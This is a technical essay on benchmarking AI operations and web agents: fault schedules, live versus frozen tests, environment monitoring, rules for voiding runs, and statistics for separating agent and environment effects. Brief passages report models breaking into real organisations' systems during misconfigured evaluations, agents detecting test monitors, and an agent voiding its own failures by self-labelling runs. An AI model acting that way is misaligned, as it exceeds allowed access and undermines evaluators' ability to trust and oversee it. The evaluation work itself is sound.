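Testers who need an environment that responds to repairs can keep it live and decide in advance what will break and when. They then let the system react and record what happens. Each agent faces the same faults, but the system may react to them differently from one run to the next.

### A timetable of faults

SRE-Marathon, in which Tian and colleagues put an agent in charge of a live application, works this way. The benchmark picks about sixty faults per run from a catalogue of 700. A seed, which is a number that starts a random-number generator, fixes the choice, so the same seed always gives the same faults in the same order. The mix of faults follows a study of serious incidents at one large cloud service. A run has four parts:

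1. The benchmark starts one of three sample applications and sends it simulated traffic.
2. For 60 minutes it adds faults, at a rate that rises fourfold. Each fault stays active for four to twelve minutes.
3. Every 120 seconds it calls the agent and gives it all the alerts so far and the agent's own notes. It stops the agent after 110 seconds.
4. For another 30 minutes it adds no new faults.

Nobody tells the agent when a fault begins. On average, about six faults are active at once, with a peak of 10 or 11. Many are code changes that pass the application's own tests and go through its normal release process, so the agent can fix them by reverting to the previous version.

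The benchmark saves the faults, alerts, telemetry, tool calls and measurements of user traffic in a sealed record, and computes the score from it afterwards. The score runs from 0 to 100, with credit for grouping a fault's alerts, locating the cause and repairing the fault. The best of the ten methods, Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5, scored 41.3. It uses fixed rules to group most alerts and calls a language model once per turn. It earned nearly all its points by grouping alerts and finding causes, and completed all three stages for only one fault. A script with no language model came second with 33.5. Tian and colleagues chose inexpensive models, so stronger ones might do better.

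The timetable makes repairs hard because a four-minute fault leaves an agent time for about two turns. In one run, Claude Code identified the broken service but first tried two settings changes that didn't help and a patch that the benchmark rejected. It then chose the right fix two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, too late for it to take effect.

A simple agent called ReAct did much better when fewer faults lasted until the end of the run. It repaired 50% of the faults in runs with five, 18% in runs with ten and 0.6% in the full-length runs. The shorter runs also differed in their seeds, clusters and intervals between turns, so the number of faults may explain only part of the gap. Still, a score of 41.3 measures how an agent performed on one particular schedule.

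The sealed record lets anyone who finds a scoring mistake correct it and rescore every earlier run without breaking another cluster. But a new agent can't investigate inside the record the way it could in Cloud-OpsBench's replays, because the record shows only what happened while the old agent was in charge.

### What a seed does not repeat

To reduce accidental changes, Tian and colleagues pin the exact version of every program, load the programs onto the single-machine cluster in advance, and turn off automatic upgrades on the larger cluster so that no unplanned restart interrupts a run. Even with these precautions, runs with the same seed can differ.

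The benchmark advances its schedule by the agent's turns rather than by the clock. Between turns, it adds or removes faults and waits for those changes to finish before calling the agent again. Deploying a code change can take minutes, so a run can last well beyond its planned 90 minutes.

In a run on a seven-machine cluster, ReAct's median repair time was 2,486 seconds (about 41 minutes), apparently based on a single repaired fault. The benchmark credits only repairs made before it removes the fault, so the delay seems to have kept this fault active for more than three times the planned maximum of twelve minutes.

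Kubernetes keeps running between the agent's turns, so these delays can change what the agent sees. For example, the alert for a restart in the past ten minutes stays active for five turns if they are two minutes apart, but for only two if delays stretch the gap to five minutes.

The agent's own actions also change the system that later faults hit. Suppose one agent shuts down the checkout service to stop its errors and another leaves it running. If the next fault is a bug in the checkout code, only the second agent will see its symptoms. A long test should measure such consequences, but after the shutdown the two agents have different tasks.

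Faults can also hide one another. The team checked each code and configuration fault by itself over five minutes, and acknowledges that a fault may be hidden when others are active. Small differences in timing can affect whether this happens. Depending on the application, 39% to 76% of alerts could have come from more than one active fault.

Tian and colleagues tested how far one run generalises by running ReAct with Kimi K2.5 on one application with three different seeds. It scored 20.1, 7.3 and 17.0. They attribute the spread to the different faults each seed selects, which is plausible and a good reason to give every agent the same seed. But they report no second run with the same seed, and the third run also used a different cluster, so the results don't show how much the score would vary if only the system's response and the model's randomness changed. Without that information, it is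 hard to judge close results, such as ReAct's average of 25.4 against 25.6 for ORBIT, the agent that never changed the system.

### Adding harmless disturbances

SREGym adds distractions on a schedule. In one experiment, Clark and colleagues tested agents on its 90 problems with and without "noise", meaning brief disturbances that are unrelated to the fault and clear by themselves. For example, the software paused or restarted unrelated pods, or put extra load on a machine. It chose two disturbances at random every fiveminutes, and each lasted two minutes. Each combination of agent and model attempted every problem three times in each condition, for a total of 270 runs with noise and 270 without.

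| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis, without → with noise | Correct diagnosis and repair, without → with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% → 62.6% | 60.7% → 53.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% → 51.5% | 54.8% → 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% → 59.3% | 53.3% → 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% → 38.1% | 27.4% → 26.7% |

Agents tended to treat the first plausible problem they found as the cause. Some found evidence of the real fault and dismissed it because it didn't fit the disturbance they were already investigating. Repair was less affected, perhaps because agents can retry it. Claude Code's repair rate barely changed, but the rate for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 61.1%, and Stratus often ran out of time.

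The paper gives no margins of error. Stratus's end-to-end success (diagnosis and repair both correct) fell by 15 points. If all the runs are independent, a rough 95% interval for that fall is 7 to 24 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. For Claude Code, the interval runs from a 15-point fall to a one-point rise. These intervals are probably somewhat too wide, because both conditions used the same 90 problems.

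SREGym has 13 problems with kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks lacked, such as failing disks and metastable failures. On these, Claude Code's end-to-end success rate was instead higher with noise, at 48.7% compared with 28.2% without it. With three runs per problem, that is 19 successes in 39 runs compared with 11.

A rough 95% interval for this 20-point rise is about zero to 42 points. The gain is only eight runs, and three problems going from failing every time to succeeding every time would more than account for it. It is also the most striking of twelve comparisons (four agent-model pairs on three groups of problems), and one of twelve could easily look impressive by chance. Codex and Stratus with Kimi K2.5 each gained one run on these problems, while Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 lost three.

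Claude Code's successful repairs on these problems rose only from 29 to 30, though noise could help with repair, for instance if a restart happened to clear a backlog. Most of the overall change came from more correct diagnoses (20 instead of 15) and from more runs in which both diagnosis and repair succeeded. About 13 runs per problem would narrow the margin of error to roughly ten points.

Because of this rise, the overall result also understates how much noise hurt Claude Code on the other 77 problems. Its success on those fell from 153 of 231 runs (66.2%) to 126 (54.5%). That 12-point fall is harder to attribute to chance than the seven-point fall overall.

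Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their disturbances are simpler than those in real systems. They don't include unusual surges in traffic, for example, or machines that slowly run out of memory.

### Which clock the schedule follows

SREGym's disturbances follow a real-time schedule, so slower agents face more of them. With noise, Codex took an average of 398 seconds to repair a problem, and Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 took 885. At one round of disturbances every five minutes, Codex would face one or two rounds per problem and Stratus about three. Stratus's slower repairs may therefore explain some of its larger fall.

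A tester can instead tie faults to the agent's tool calls, so that its speed doesn't affect how many faults it meets. However, an agent that makes more calls to check its work also meets more faults. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) gave each call a set chance of failing, for example through a timeout. One type of agent met 47 faults and another met 52.

Simulated environments can also control when time passes. In VendingBench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated business, time moves forward only when the agent acts. According to *ARE* (2025), VendingBench delivers new events, such as customer purchases, in one batch each simulated morning. The agent isn't penalized for being slow, but the test can't show whether it would respond in time.

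In contrast, *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a test from Meta, keeps simulated time running while the model thinks. It simulates a phone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. Its 1,120 scenarios have scripts that schedule events at a fixed time or a set interval after another event. In one task, the agent asks its user's colleagues who is supposed to order a taxi. If nobody replies within three minutes, the agent has to order one itself.

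Suppose a script makes a colleague reply 60 seconds after the agent's message. An agent that takes 20 seconds per step receives the reply after three steps, while one that takes 90 seconds per step is still on its first. In this case, that difference in timing is part of what the test measures.

An overloaded model provider could also make an agent look slow. To keep outages and request limits from disrupting the timing, the simulation pauses while it waits for the model and then moves its clock forward by a matching amount. This is much harder on a live cluster, where Kubernetes, the databases and the traffic all run in real time.

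GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning had the best overall score, 42%, but did badly on time-sensitive tasks. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Froger and colleagues ran each scenario three times because a fixed script doesn't remove the model's randomness.

### Successive versions of one website

Testers can also schedule changes between runs. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) contains an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions modelled on different periods of web design. Some early versions put the search box at the bottom of the page, and the fifth version of the shop has pop-up adverts. The articles, products and 231 goals stay the same in every version, which gives 1,386 tasks in total.

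This separates the effect of a redesign from the effect of changes in the site's information, which isn't possible on a live website. People completed about 97% of the tasks in every version. One model, Qwen-3 VL 8B, succeeded in 20% to 28% of tasks when it read the pages' code, and in 3% to 21% when it worked from screenshots with labelled buttons and links. Redesigns usually change a page's appearance more than its code, which may explain why the model had more trouble with screenshots.

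Ishmam and Marino also trained a smaller text model, Qwen-3 4B, to imitate successful runs by a stronger agent. The table shows its success rates on each version:

| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on these sites | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Version 1 only | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

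Each figure comes from about 309 runs, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. But training on version 1 roughly halved the model's success on version 5. The model trained on five versions did almost as well on the sixth, which it had never seen. It also had about five times as many training examples, so variety may not fully explain its higher scores.

These results help explain why MindAct, which was trained on stored pages, did worse than GPT-4 on live websites. TimeWarp uses the same scoring throughout, unlike that comparison, and still finds that a model trained on one design does worse on others.

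The experiment is limited as a forecast because it tested only small open models. Its versions also span decades of web design, so an ordinary redesign would probably do less damage. And because the information never changes, the experiment can't show how agents cope with new prices or missing products.

### The dispute over live and frozen tests

Clark and colleagues advise test builders to use live environments instead of snapshots, citing Cloud-OpsBench as an example of a snapshot. They argue that running real systems involves incomplete signals, noise and changing state. They say a snapshot reduces the work to sorting through logs and leaves out the skills a test should measure, which are forming hypotheses, probing the system and watching how it responds.

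That criticism applies more to tests that give the agent a fixed set of files than to Cloud-OpsBench, where the agent still forms hypotheses and chooses what to query next. It can't, however, change anything and see how the system responds.

Wang and colleagues object that live runs can't guarantee two agents the same incident, because the same fault may do more damage in one run than in another. They concede that repeated runs can estimate each agent's average performance, but say the agents still won't see identical evidence.

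Identical evidence matters most when testers compare investigations step by step or can do only a few runs. It matters less for average success rates, because over many runs both agents should get a similar mix of mild and severe incidents. But doing many runs takes a long time. SREGym's experiment used 2,160 runs, which took the agents nearly 490 hours based on the reported average repair times, not counting setup and cleanup.

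Both teams accept part of the other's case. Wang and colleagues write that variation between live runs is valuable for testing robustness, and Clark and colleagues call recorded data valuable for finding causes. They differ mainly on whether a diagnosis test should include watching the system react. The choice depends on what a tester wants to know:

| Purpose | More suitable test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
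| Compare two models that only diagnose faults | Frozen | Both get the same evidence |
| Check whether an agent gathered enough evidence | Frozen | Testers know what every query would have returned |
| Decide whether an agent may repair real systems | Live | The system has to respond to the repair |
| Measure the effect of unrelated disturbances | Live, with scheduled disturbances and many runs | The agent has to work while conditions change |

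A frozen test can include some noise, because it keeps any disturbances present during recording. A seeded live test can give two agents the same faults but not the same evidence. Neither paper reports testing the same agents on the same faults in both live and recorded tests. If both methods ranked the agents alike, developers could use the cheaper recordings for most comparisons of how well agents diagnose faults, and use live runs to test repairs.

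## Monitoring the environment as well as the agent

Testers know from a schedule which faults their software should have injected and when, but they still have to find out whether each fault took hold, how long it lasted and what else went wrong in the meantime. Pienaar therefore concluded that a test environment needs its own monitor. Testers can compare the monitor's record with the log of the agent's actions to decide whether a run is evidence about the agent.

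### Before the run

A run should start from a healthy system, or an old failure may be mistaken for the new one. Wang and colleagues' software restores a clean state. If the fault will affect a service that users reach, the software also sends a request through the whole application and checks that it succeeds.

Testers also need to know which versions they are running. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) describes software for testing web agents that records the versions of the benchmark, software packages and operating system with each study. It also records the time and the commit hash, which identifies the exact state of the code. If a score changes at the same time as one of these versions, the tester can check that change first. A live website has no version number that visitors can record, so the closest equivalent is a saved copy of the pages the task needs.

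Tools need a test with a known answer, because a tool can respond normally and still be wrong. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026) describes agent-breakage, a framework that injects faults into a cluster and lets the agent look up reports on similar past incidents. In an early version, the search sometimes returned three reports or fewer when dozens should have matched. The database index was working as documented, so checking only that the tool responded would have missed the problem. The team noticed it only because runs that should have been nearly identical varied implausibly. Sending one query several times and counting the matches would have been a more direct test.

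Testers should also confirm what the environment is connected to. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations, in which the testers were mistaken about the environment.

### Checking that the fault has taken hold

After injecting a fault, Wang and colleagues' software checks up to three things. For the Service whose selector didn't match its pods' labels, they would be roughly these:

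1. The defect is present: the selector and the labels differ.
2. The component has failed in the expected way: the Service has no pods behind it.
3. The expected symptom has appeared elsewhere: requests that depend on the Service fail.

If a check fails, the software reports a likely reason, such as a missing precondition, a fault that was too weak, or a recovery by Kubernetes that masked the fault. It can then adjust the target or strength of the fault and start again from a clean system, but it can't change the kind of fault or the conditions for passing. After three failed corrections, it rejects the case.

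Tian and colleagues also require that the system can recover. Before adding a faulty code change or setting to SRE-Marathon's catalogue, they compare the five minutes before the change with the five minutes after it, under the same kind of traffic. The expected error message must appear only after the change, and the application must keep serving requests. The fault must also cause at least four server errors a minute on average, ten new error entries a minute in the logs, or a restart.

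An error message alone doesn't prove that the faulty code is running, so the team checks that text from the faulty change is in the new version of the program and in no earlier one. For a faulty setting, they restore the original value, repeat the whole test and count only the second result. The benchmark must then remove the fault by its usual method. Afterward, the original code or setting must be back, the service must handle requests again, and the error message must be gone.

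Other faults can still hide a fault's symptoms in a later run, so the benchmark also runs a short symptom check while the agent works. A long check before each run would be safer for lasting faults, but short ones, such as a failed pod that Kubernetes replaces in eight seconds, would end before the agent started.

### During the run

While the agent works, the monitor should repeat the fault check and test whether users can still get a response. The interval between checks limits what it can detect. If it checks every 30 seconds, it has only an 8/30 chance (about 27%) of catching an eight-second outage.

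Agent-breakage can require a condition to hold continuously for a set time before it counts. This prevents a momentary recovery from being mistaken for a repair. But a tester who stores only the result loses any record of short interruptions, so it is better to store the individual measurements and apply the time requirement afterwards.

The monitor also has to cover the machines that run the application. Tian and colleagues found that slow disk writes destabilised the software that controls their single-machine cluster, so they moved its database, etcd, into memory. An agent tested before that change could have encountered failures that the testers hadn't scheduled. Processor load, memory, disk delays and the model provider's request limits are therefore worth recording.

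Tool errors are harder to interpret because an error is sometimes the correct reply, such as when an agent asks for a pod that doesn't exist. If a tool times out, the harness can call it again with a request known to work. Odmark and colleagues separate framework errors, such as a crash in the fault injector or a tool call sent to the wrong place, from reasoning errors, such as a wrong diagnosis. They exclude runs with framework errors from all claims about the agent and report those runs separately. The framework has to assign this label, because an agent that could choose it could void its own failures.

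### After the run

When the agent has finished, the harness restores the environment and repeats the checks it made at the start. A request can succeed while work is still pending, as the delayed-write demonstration showed, so the harness has to wait for that work to finish before it checks.

If the environment can't be restored, the next run should not begin. The finished run may also need review. For example, a full disk that blocks the reset may already have blocked the agent, or the agent may have filled it.

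### A sample record

Suppose the fault is a wrong port in a shop's declared state, and the agent has to get the shop working again. The monitor places a test order every ten seconds. All the entries use the same clock:

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Harness | Clean cluster, expected versions, test order succeeds |
| 10:02:00 | Harness | Changes the port from 8080 to 8081 |
| 10:02:40 | Monitor | Port is 8081, test order fails |
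| 10:03:00 | Agent | Starts work |
| 10:05:10 | Agent | Reads the shop's logs |
| 10:06:20 | Monitor | Port is 8081, test order fails |
| 10:06:30 | Monitor | Port is 8080, test order succeeds |
| 10:08:00 | Agent | Reports that the shop is working |
| 10:10:00 | Harness | Restores the clean state, test order succeeds |

The port changed between 10:06:20 and 10:06:30, but the agent had only read data. Something else must have corrected it, perhaps a repository tool that nobody had switched off. The run is not a valid test of repair, although a scorer that checked only the final state would have recorded a success.

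If the log had shown the agent changing the port to 8080 at 10:06:24, the run would be valid and the repair would count. If the agent had instead restarted the repository tool at 10:06:10, the run would need review, because the restart might have prompted the tool to restore the port. Without a shared clock, the tester might void a genuine repair. For example, if the agent's clock were 20 seconds fast, the command from 10:06:24 would appear at 10:06:44, after the recovery.

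Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends a similar third status for checks on code. A result is "indeterminate" if there is no evidence that the checking software ran on the intended version of the code. For instance, a test program that times out on an overloaded machine provides no evidence about the code. The remedy is to repeat the check under a new identifier and keep both results. Jarmak's record also includes the versions of the code and the checker, the environment's configuration, the times and the raw output.

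### Running a reference solution

A record covers what happened in one run. To find out whether a task still works, a tester can run its reference solution, a stored sequence of actions known to solve it. For the wrong port, the probe has four steps:

1. Restore the system and inject the fault.
2. Run the scorer, which should report a failure.
3. Change the port back to 8080.
4. Run the scorer again, which should now report a success.

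If the last step fails, the cause must be in the environment, the scorer or the stored solution, because no agent took part. Without the second step, the probe would fail to detect self-repair. If the repository tool had already corrected the port, the stored fix would change nothing, and the scorer would still report a success.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a benchmark that supports this probe. It has ten purpose-built websites and 1,800 tasks, each with a stored solution and a seed that fixes how the website behaves. On a live website, the probe may fail simply because a redesign has made the stored clicks useless, so someone has to look at the page before removing the task.

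A reference solution also follows only one route, so it could pass while the search page that most agents use is down. And one pass is weak evidence against an intermittent fault. If a fault in the environment spoils 10% of runs at random, a single probe misses it nine times out of ten. A tester needs 29 probes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

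### Replaying an old run

The other probe repeats each action in G from an earlier run and compares each old reply R with the new one, using the notation from the first section. No model chooses the actions, so model randomness can't cause a difference. The earlier run doesn't have to be successful, so the probe can cover pages and commands that real agents use but the reference solution doesn't. BrowserGym's tools include ReproducibilityAgent, an agent for this kind of work.

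In the ten-website benchmark, the same actions should produce the same behaviour, so any difference is a warning. On a live cluster, however, pod names and timestamps differ every time. A tester can replay the actions on two copies that should be identical and ignore whatever differs between them, but that could hide a real change. For example, a pod's age always differs a little, yet it may be the only sign that Kubernetes replaced the pod.

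The first difference is the most informative. Suppose the third reply used to contain a "Book" button and no longer does. The next action, a click on that button, will fail, and so will most of the later actions, even though only one thing may have changed.

A replay can also run too fast. An agent that thinks for ten seconds before each of 30 commands takes at least five minutes. A replay without those pauses might finish within a minute and encounter a fault that was gone by the time the agent got there, so the tester has to keep the original delays. Replaying also repeats any purchases, messages and deletions, so a probe on a live website is limited to read-only actions.

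Both probes miss changes to parts of the environment that the old agent and the reference solution don't use. For example, a new agent may be the first to open a page that has been broken for months.

A tester can also use the stored run to check the scorer. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026), which describes a way to build agent tests from telemetry, includes a procedure that rescores a saved run without running the model. If the score changes, neither the agent nor the environment can be the reason, because neither was running. The benchmark can also repeat its selection of tasks and recompute the stored answers from the original telemetry. A tester can use these checks to tell whether a discrepancy began with the choice of tasks, the stored answers or the scoring.

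### Scheduled checks of the tasks

Some tasks stop working between test runs. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) present KNOWS, a set of 110 tasks in which agents search the live web and produce documents, spreadsheets or slides. They tried to choose information that doesn't depend on the date or on one website. Even so, their scorers rely on 23 web addresses and on stored website data for 20 tasks, and the team has committed to checking these by hand periodically.

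Gill and colleagues will compare automatic checks with the manual ones and switch once the automatic checks prove consistently accurate. If a task no longer works, they will update or replace it, publish a new version of the benchmark and archive the old one. Checking by hand is slow but sensible, since a program can easily accept a page that loads but no longer contains the right information. But a person using an ordinary browser may get past a block that stops an agent. And if a monthly check finds a broken page, any run since the previous check could be affected. Checking just before and after each batch of runs would leave fewer runs in doubt.

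Datadog runs its agent on its full set of test cases every week and, Barton reports, sends an alert when overall performance deviates significantly. In one case, a new reasoning strategy had done well on a small subset but made the agent worse on the full set. The weekly run mainly checks the agent, but if nobody has changed the agent, an alert is also a reason to inspect the test.

If 20 cases start failing and 20 others start passing, the overall average stays the same and no alert goes out. Datadog also stores the score of every case in every run, so its engineers can look for these changes.

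*AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) reports that Google tests its own operations agents every night on a rolling collection of recent incidents. This keeps the test close to current work, but a lower score one night could simply mean that the newest incidents were harder. A rolling collection is therefore a poor check on the environment unless some of its cases stay the same.

Results from other teams can also help detect changes in the environment. BrowserGym's developers keep a journal of results that lists the agent, benchmark and software versions, and their leaderboard has a place for reproduced results. If several teams try to reproduce an old result with the same agent and all score lower, the benchmark has probably changed.

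### Telling the agent's damage from the environment's

An agent can cause the same errors that a failing environment does. For example, it might fill a disk with log files, causing every tool that writes to the disk to fail. If the tester voids the run because the tools failed, the test results will leave out the agent's mistake.

KNOWS shows how much this can affect a score. Gill and colleagues examined 2,697 checks on the work of Comet, an AI agent built into a browser. Comet failed 939 of them. In 158 of these failures, the intended check never ran, most often because the agent hadn't produced the content to be checked. Another 114 of the failed checks needed the agent's browsing history, which wasn't available.

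| Treatment of the failed checks | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| Count all 939 as failures | 65% |
| Leave out the 114 without a browsing history | 68% |
| Also leave out the 158 that never ran | 72% |

Leaving out the 114 is reasonable because nobody could tell whether the agent had visited the right pages, but leaving out all 158 would reward the agent for missing content. Some of the 158 may have failed for other reasons, such as unavailable reference data, so someone would need to sort them to produce a fair score.

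Knowing the order of events helps testers assign responsibility. Before the agent makes certain kinds of change, Agent-breakage saves the state of the affected part of the cluster. It then monitors the service for the next few seconds and reverses the change if the service gets worse. This gives the tester a before-and-after comparison for each of those changes. The record must also include the reversals, or they will look like the cluster repairing itself.

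Damage that spreads is harder to trace. An agent might restart a database, and the retries that follow might bring down a service the agent never touched. A tester can replay the agent's changes on a fresh copy of the environment and see whether the service fails again. If it fails repeatedly on copies with those changes but not on copies without them, the agent probably caused the damage.

### When monitoring interferes or fails

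Health checks add traffic, and the extra traffic can hide a fault. Suppose the shop receives ten requests a second and 12% of them fail, enough to set off SRE-Marathon's 10% alert. If a monitor adds three successful requests a second, the failure rate becomes

1.2 / 13 ≈ 9.2%,

and the alert stays silent. Frequent checks can also use up the spare capacity of a system that is close to a metastable failure. Running the no-action run with the same monitoring would at least expose both runs to the same load.

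An agent may notice the monitor too. It might investigate the test orders as suspicious traffic, or conclude from them that it is in a test. Tian and colleagues hide the benchmark's own telemetry from the agent. They also inject some faults from a namespace (a separate compartment of the cluster) that the agent can't see. The monitor still adds load when its telemetry is hidden, so the tester has to keep the checks light.

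The monitor can also stop working. Agent-breakage has an option that counts a condition as met if the source of its measurements is unreachable. This is convenient on a small cluster with no metrics server, but if the condition is "requests succeed again", a broken monitor could lead the test to record a repair that never happened. Gill and colleagues found that ten of the 1,706 passes in KNOWS came without a substantive check, for reasons such as an unreachable source. That is a small share, and they could measure it because they gave such passes their own category.

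For one of its three applications, SRE-Marathon raises an alert when part of the telemetry system has been down for 30 seconds. The agent receives this alert with the others, and the benchmark's scripted baseline responds with a restart. That may be realistic, since engineers also maintain their monitoring systems. But testers need a separate alert that doesn't depend on the agent's response to know whether a run is valid.

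### Deciding which runs to discard

Testers are more likely to look for an excuse when an agent they built fails. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 runs. The tester inspects only the 50 failures, finds minor environment problems in ten of them and voids those ten. The score rises to 50/90, or 56%. If ten of the successful runs had the same problems, voiding those as well would have left the score at 40/80, or 50%.

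Repeating failed runs is worse because it inflates the score. An agent that passes half the time would score 75% if the tester retried each failure once and kept the better result. Jarmak considers a repeated check legitimate only if the record shows that the environment changed while the work and the checker stayed the same.

Odmark and colleagues wrote down before their experiment what they would conclude from each possible result, so that they couldn't present an ambiguous one as a success. Testers can treat void runs in the same way, with a rule such as this:

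1. Before the first run, list the conditions that void a run, for example a fault that never appeared or a monitor that was down for more than 30 seconds.
2. Have software apply the list to every run, passed or failed, without access to the scores.
3. Give unclear cases to a reviewer who sees the environment's record and the agent's commands but not the score or the agent's name.
4. Repeat a void run with the same task and versions, at most twice. If it is void each time, leave the task out for every agent.
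5. Keep all attempts, and publish the number of void runs for each agent.

The rule limits the bias but doesn't remove it, because a reviewer can often guess the score from the record, as in the shop example. Publishing the void runs lets readers see how much the score depends on them. If an agent passes 50 runs, fails 40 and has ten void ones that nobody repeated, its score is 56%, but it could have been anywhere from 50% to 60% had those ten runs been valid. A rival agent's score of 58% would not be clearly better.

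Even a rule that software applies blindly can favour fast agents. If the environment has a 1% chance of breaking in any minute, about 5% of five-minute runs would be void, compared with 26% of half-hour runs. Repeating the void runs doesn't fully solve this, because short attempts are still more likely to finish before the environment breaks. If one agent has far more void runs than another, the tester should make the environment more reliable before comparing their scores.

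## Separating changes in the agent from changes in the environment

Two valid scores from different dates can differ because the agent changed or because the environment did. Suppose a team's old agent scored 60% in January and its replacement scores 54% in June. The new agent may be worse, but the websites or clusters in the test may also have changed in those five months.

### The four parts of a score change

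Let S(agent, environment) be the score an agent would average over many runs in one version of the environment. The observed change is then

observed change = A + E + I + ε

- A, the agent effect, is S(new, January) − S(old, January). It is what the new agent would have gained if the environment had stayed the same.
- E, the environment effect, is S(old, June) − S(old, January). It is what the old agent gained or lost because the environment changed.
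- I, the interaction, is [S(new, June) − S(new, January)] − E. It is how much better or worse the new agent copes with the change than the old one does.
- ε is random error, the gap between the scores the team happened to get and the long-run averages.

Two scores can't separate these parts, so the team reruns the old agent in June, and it scores 48%.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 60% | 48% |
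| New agent | Not run | 54% |

The old agent lost 12 points between January and June, so the estimate of E is −12. In June, the new agent beat the old one by 6 points, so the estimate of A + I is 6. These add up to the apparent loss of 6 points (−12 + 6 = −6).

With 100 tasks per agent and independent runs, the standard error of the 6-point gain is

√(0.54 × 0.46/100 + 0.48 × 0.52/100) ≈ 0.07, or 7 points.

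The 95% interval for the new agent's effect runs from an 8-point loss to a 20-point gain, so the team hasn't established that the new agent is better. The interval for the environment's effect runs from a 26-point loss to a 2-point gain, so the team hasn't quite established that the environment got harder either. Both estimates also depend on the same rerun of the old agent. If the old agent was unlucky in June and its long-run score in the June environment is 52%, the change in environment lowered the score by 8 points and the new agent raised it by only 2.

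### Comparing the agents task by task

That calculation treats the agents' results as unrelated. If both agents attempt the same 100 tasks, their results are usually correlated, because a task that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends subtracting the scores task by task and computing the error from those differences.

Suppose both agents pass 40 tasks, only the new one passes 14, only the old one passes 8, and both fail 38. The difference is +1 on 14 tasks, −1 on 8 and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.06 and its variance is 0.22 − 0.06², or about 0.216. The standard error is

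√(0.216/100) ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 points.

The interval shrinks to between −3 and 15 points without a single extra run. It still includes zero, so the team needs more data.

Repeating each task helps because a single run can be very misleading. On the expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench*, Qwen beat Gemini in one round, and Gemini beat Qwen by 0.70 to 0.10 in another. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this variation between runs from the variation due to the choice of tasks. Averaging repeated runs reduces only the first kind. For example, if two models each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, the gap between them has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing, which compares the models' results problem by problem, lowers that threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaged repeats lowers it to between 2 and 4.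 HumanEval doesn't involve agents, so the reductions could differ in an agent test.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs a team needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain in an agent's score. With 500 coding tasks and a typical amount of variation, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs per agent, and a 1-point gain takes about 36. Scores on 100 similar tasks would vary about √5 times as much from run to run, so detecting a 6-point gain would take roughly five runs per agent. Those runs would show whether the new agent is better on those 100 tasks in June, but the result might differ on other tasks.

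Some tasks need more repeats than others. In *AgentLens*'s five runs of one configuration, 15 test points passed every time and one failed every time, so repeating those 16 added little. A team could use most of its extra runs on the unstable tasks, as long as it averages each task's runs and then weights all tasks equally.

### Why the interaction stays unknown

Even unlimited runs in June couldn't divide the 6-point gain between A and I. That depends on what the new agent would have scored in January:

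| New agent's January score | A | I | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | +6 | It is no better in January's environment but copes better with the changes |
| 66% | +6 | 0 | It is equally far ahead in both environments |
| 72% | +12 | −6 | It was far ahead and lost half its lead when the environment changed |

All three fit the team's scores. To choose among them, the team needs a January snapshot in which the new agent can still run.

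Ishmam and Marino had every version of TimeWarp's websites, so they could check whether the effect of training depended on a site's design. They found that what text agents learned from training on a single version didn't carry over well to others. A team with only one version to test on couldn't have detected this.

A + I is enough for choosing an agent to use in June. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which analyzes 54 models on nine benchmarks, explains that when two models face the same tasks under the same conditions, anything that shifts both scores equally cancels out, and only effects that differ between the models can change their order. So if the June environment is harder for every agent by the same amount, the choice stays the same. But a team that wants to know whether its work improved the agent in general, or expects the environment to change again, also needs the interaction.

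A crossed design runs every agent version in every environment version. The old agent should therefore run in the snapshot too, even though it already scored about 60% in the live environment in January. If it scores 70% in the snapshot, the snapshot may be easier than the live environment was.

Measuring an interaction takes many runs because all four scores contribute error. With 100 independent runs for each score, the standard error is about 10 points, and reducing it to 3 would take about 1,100 runs for each. Pairing and repeats reduce that number. With more than two versions, a team can adapt the method in *MedicalHarness* (2026), which runs every model under every harness several times and divides the variation in scores among the model, the harness, their interaction and repeated runs. The team would use environment versions in place of the harnesses.

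### Alternating the agents and keeping a reference

The environment can also change during the June tests. Suppose the team runs four batches in a day, and growing load on a service costs every agent nothing in the first batch, then 2, 4 and 6 points. The order of the batches can create a difference between two equally good agents:

| Order | Old agent's average loss | New agent's average loss | False difference |
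|---|---|---|---|
| Old, old, new, new | 1 point | 5 points | New looks 4 points worse |
| Old, new, old, new | 2 points | 4 points | New looks 2 points worse |
| Old, new, new, old | 3 points | 3 points | None |

The bottom row cancels only a steady trend. If conditions vary unpredictably, many short batches in random order are safer. The team can also run both agents at the same time on separate copies of the environment, as long as the copies don't compete for the same machine. If the agents take turns on one copy, the team has to fully reset it between turns.

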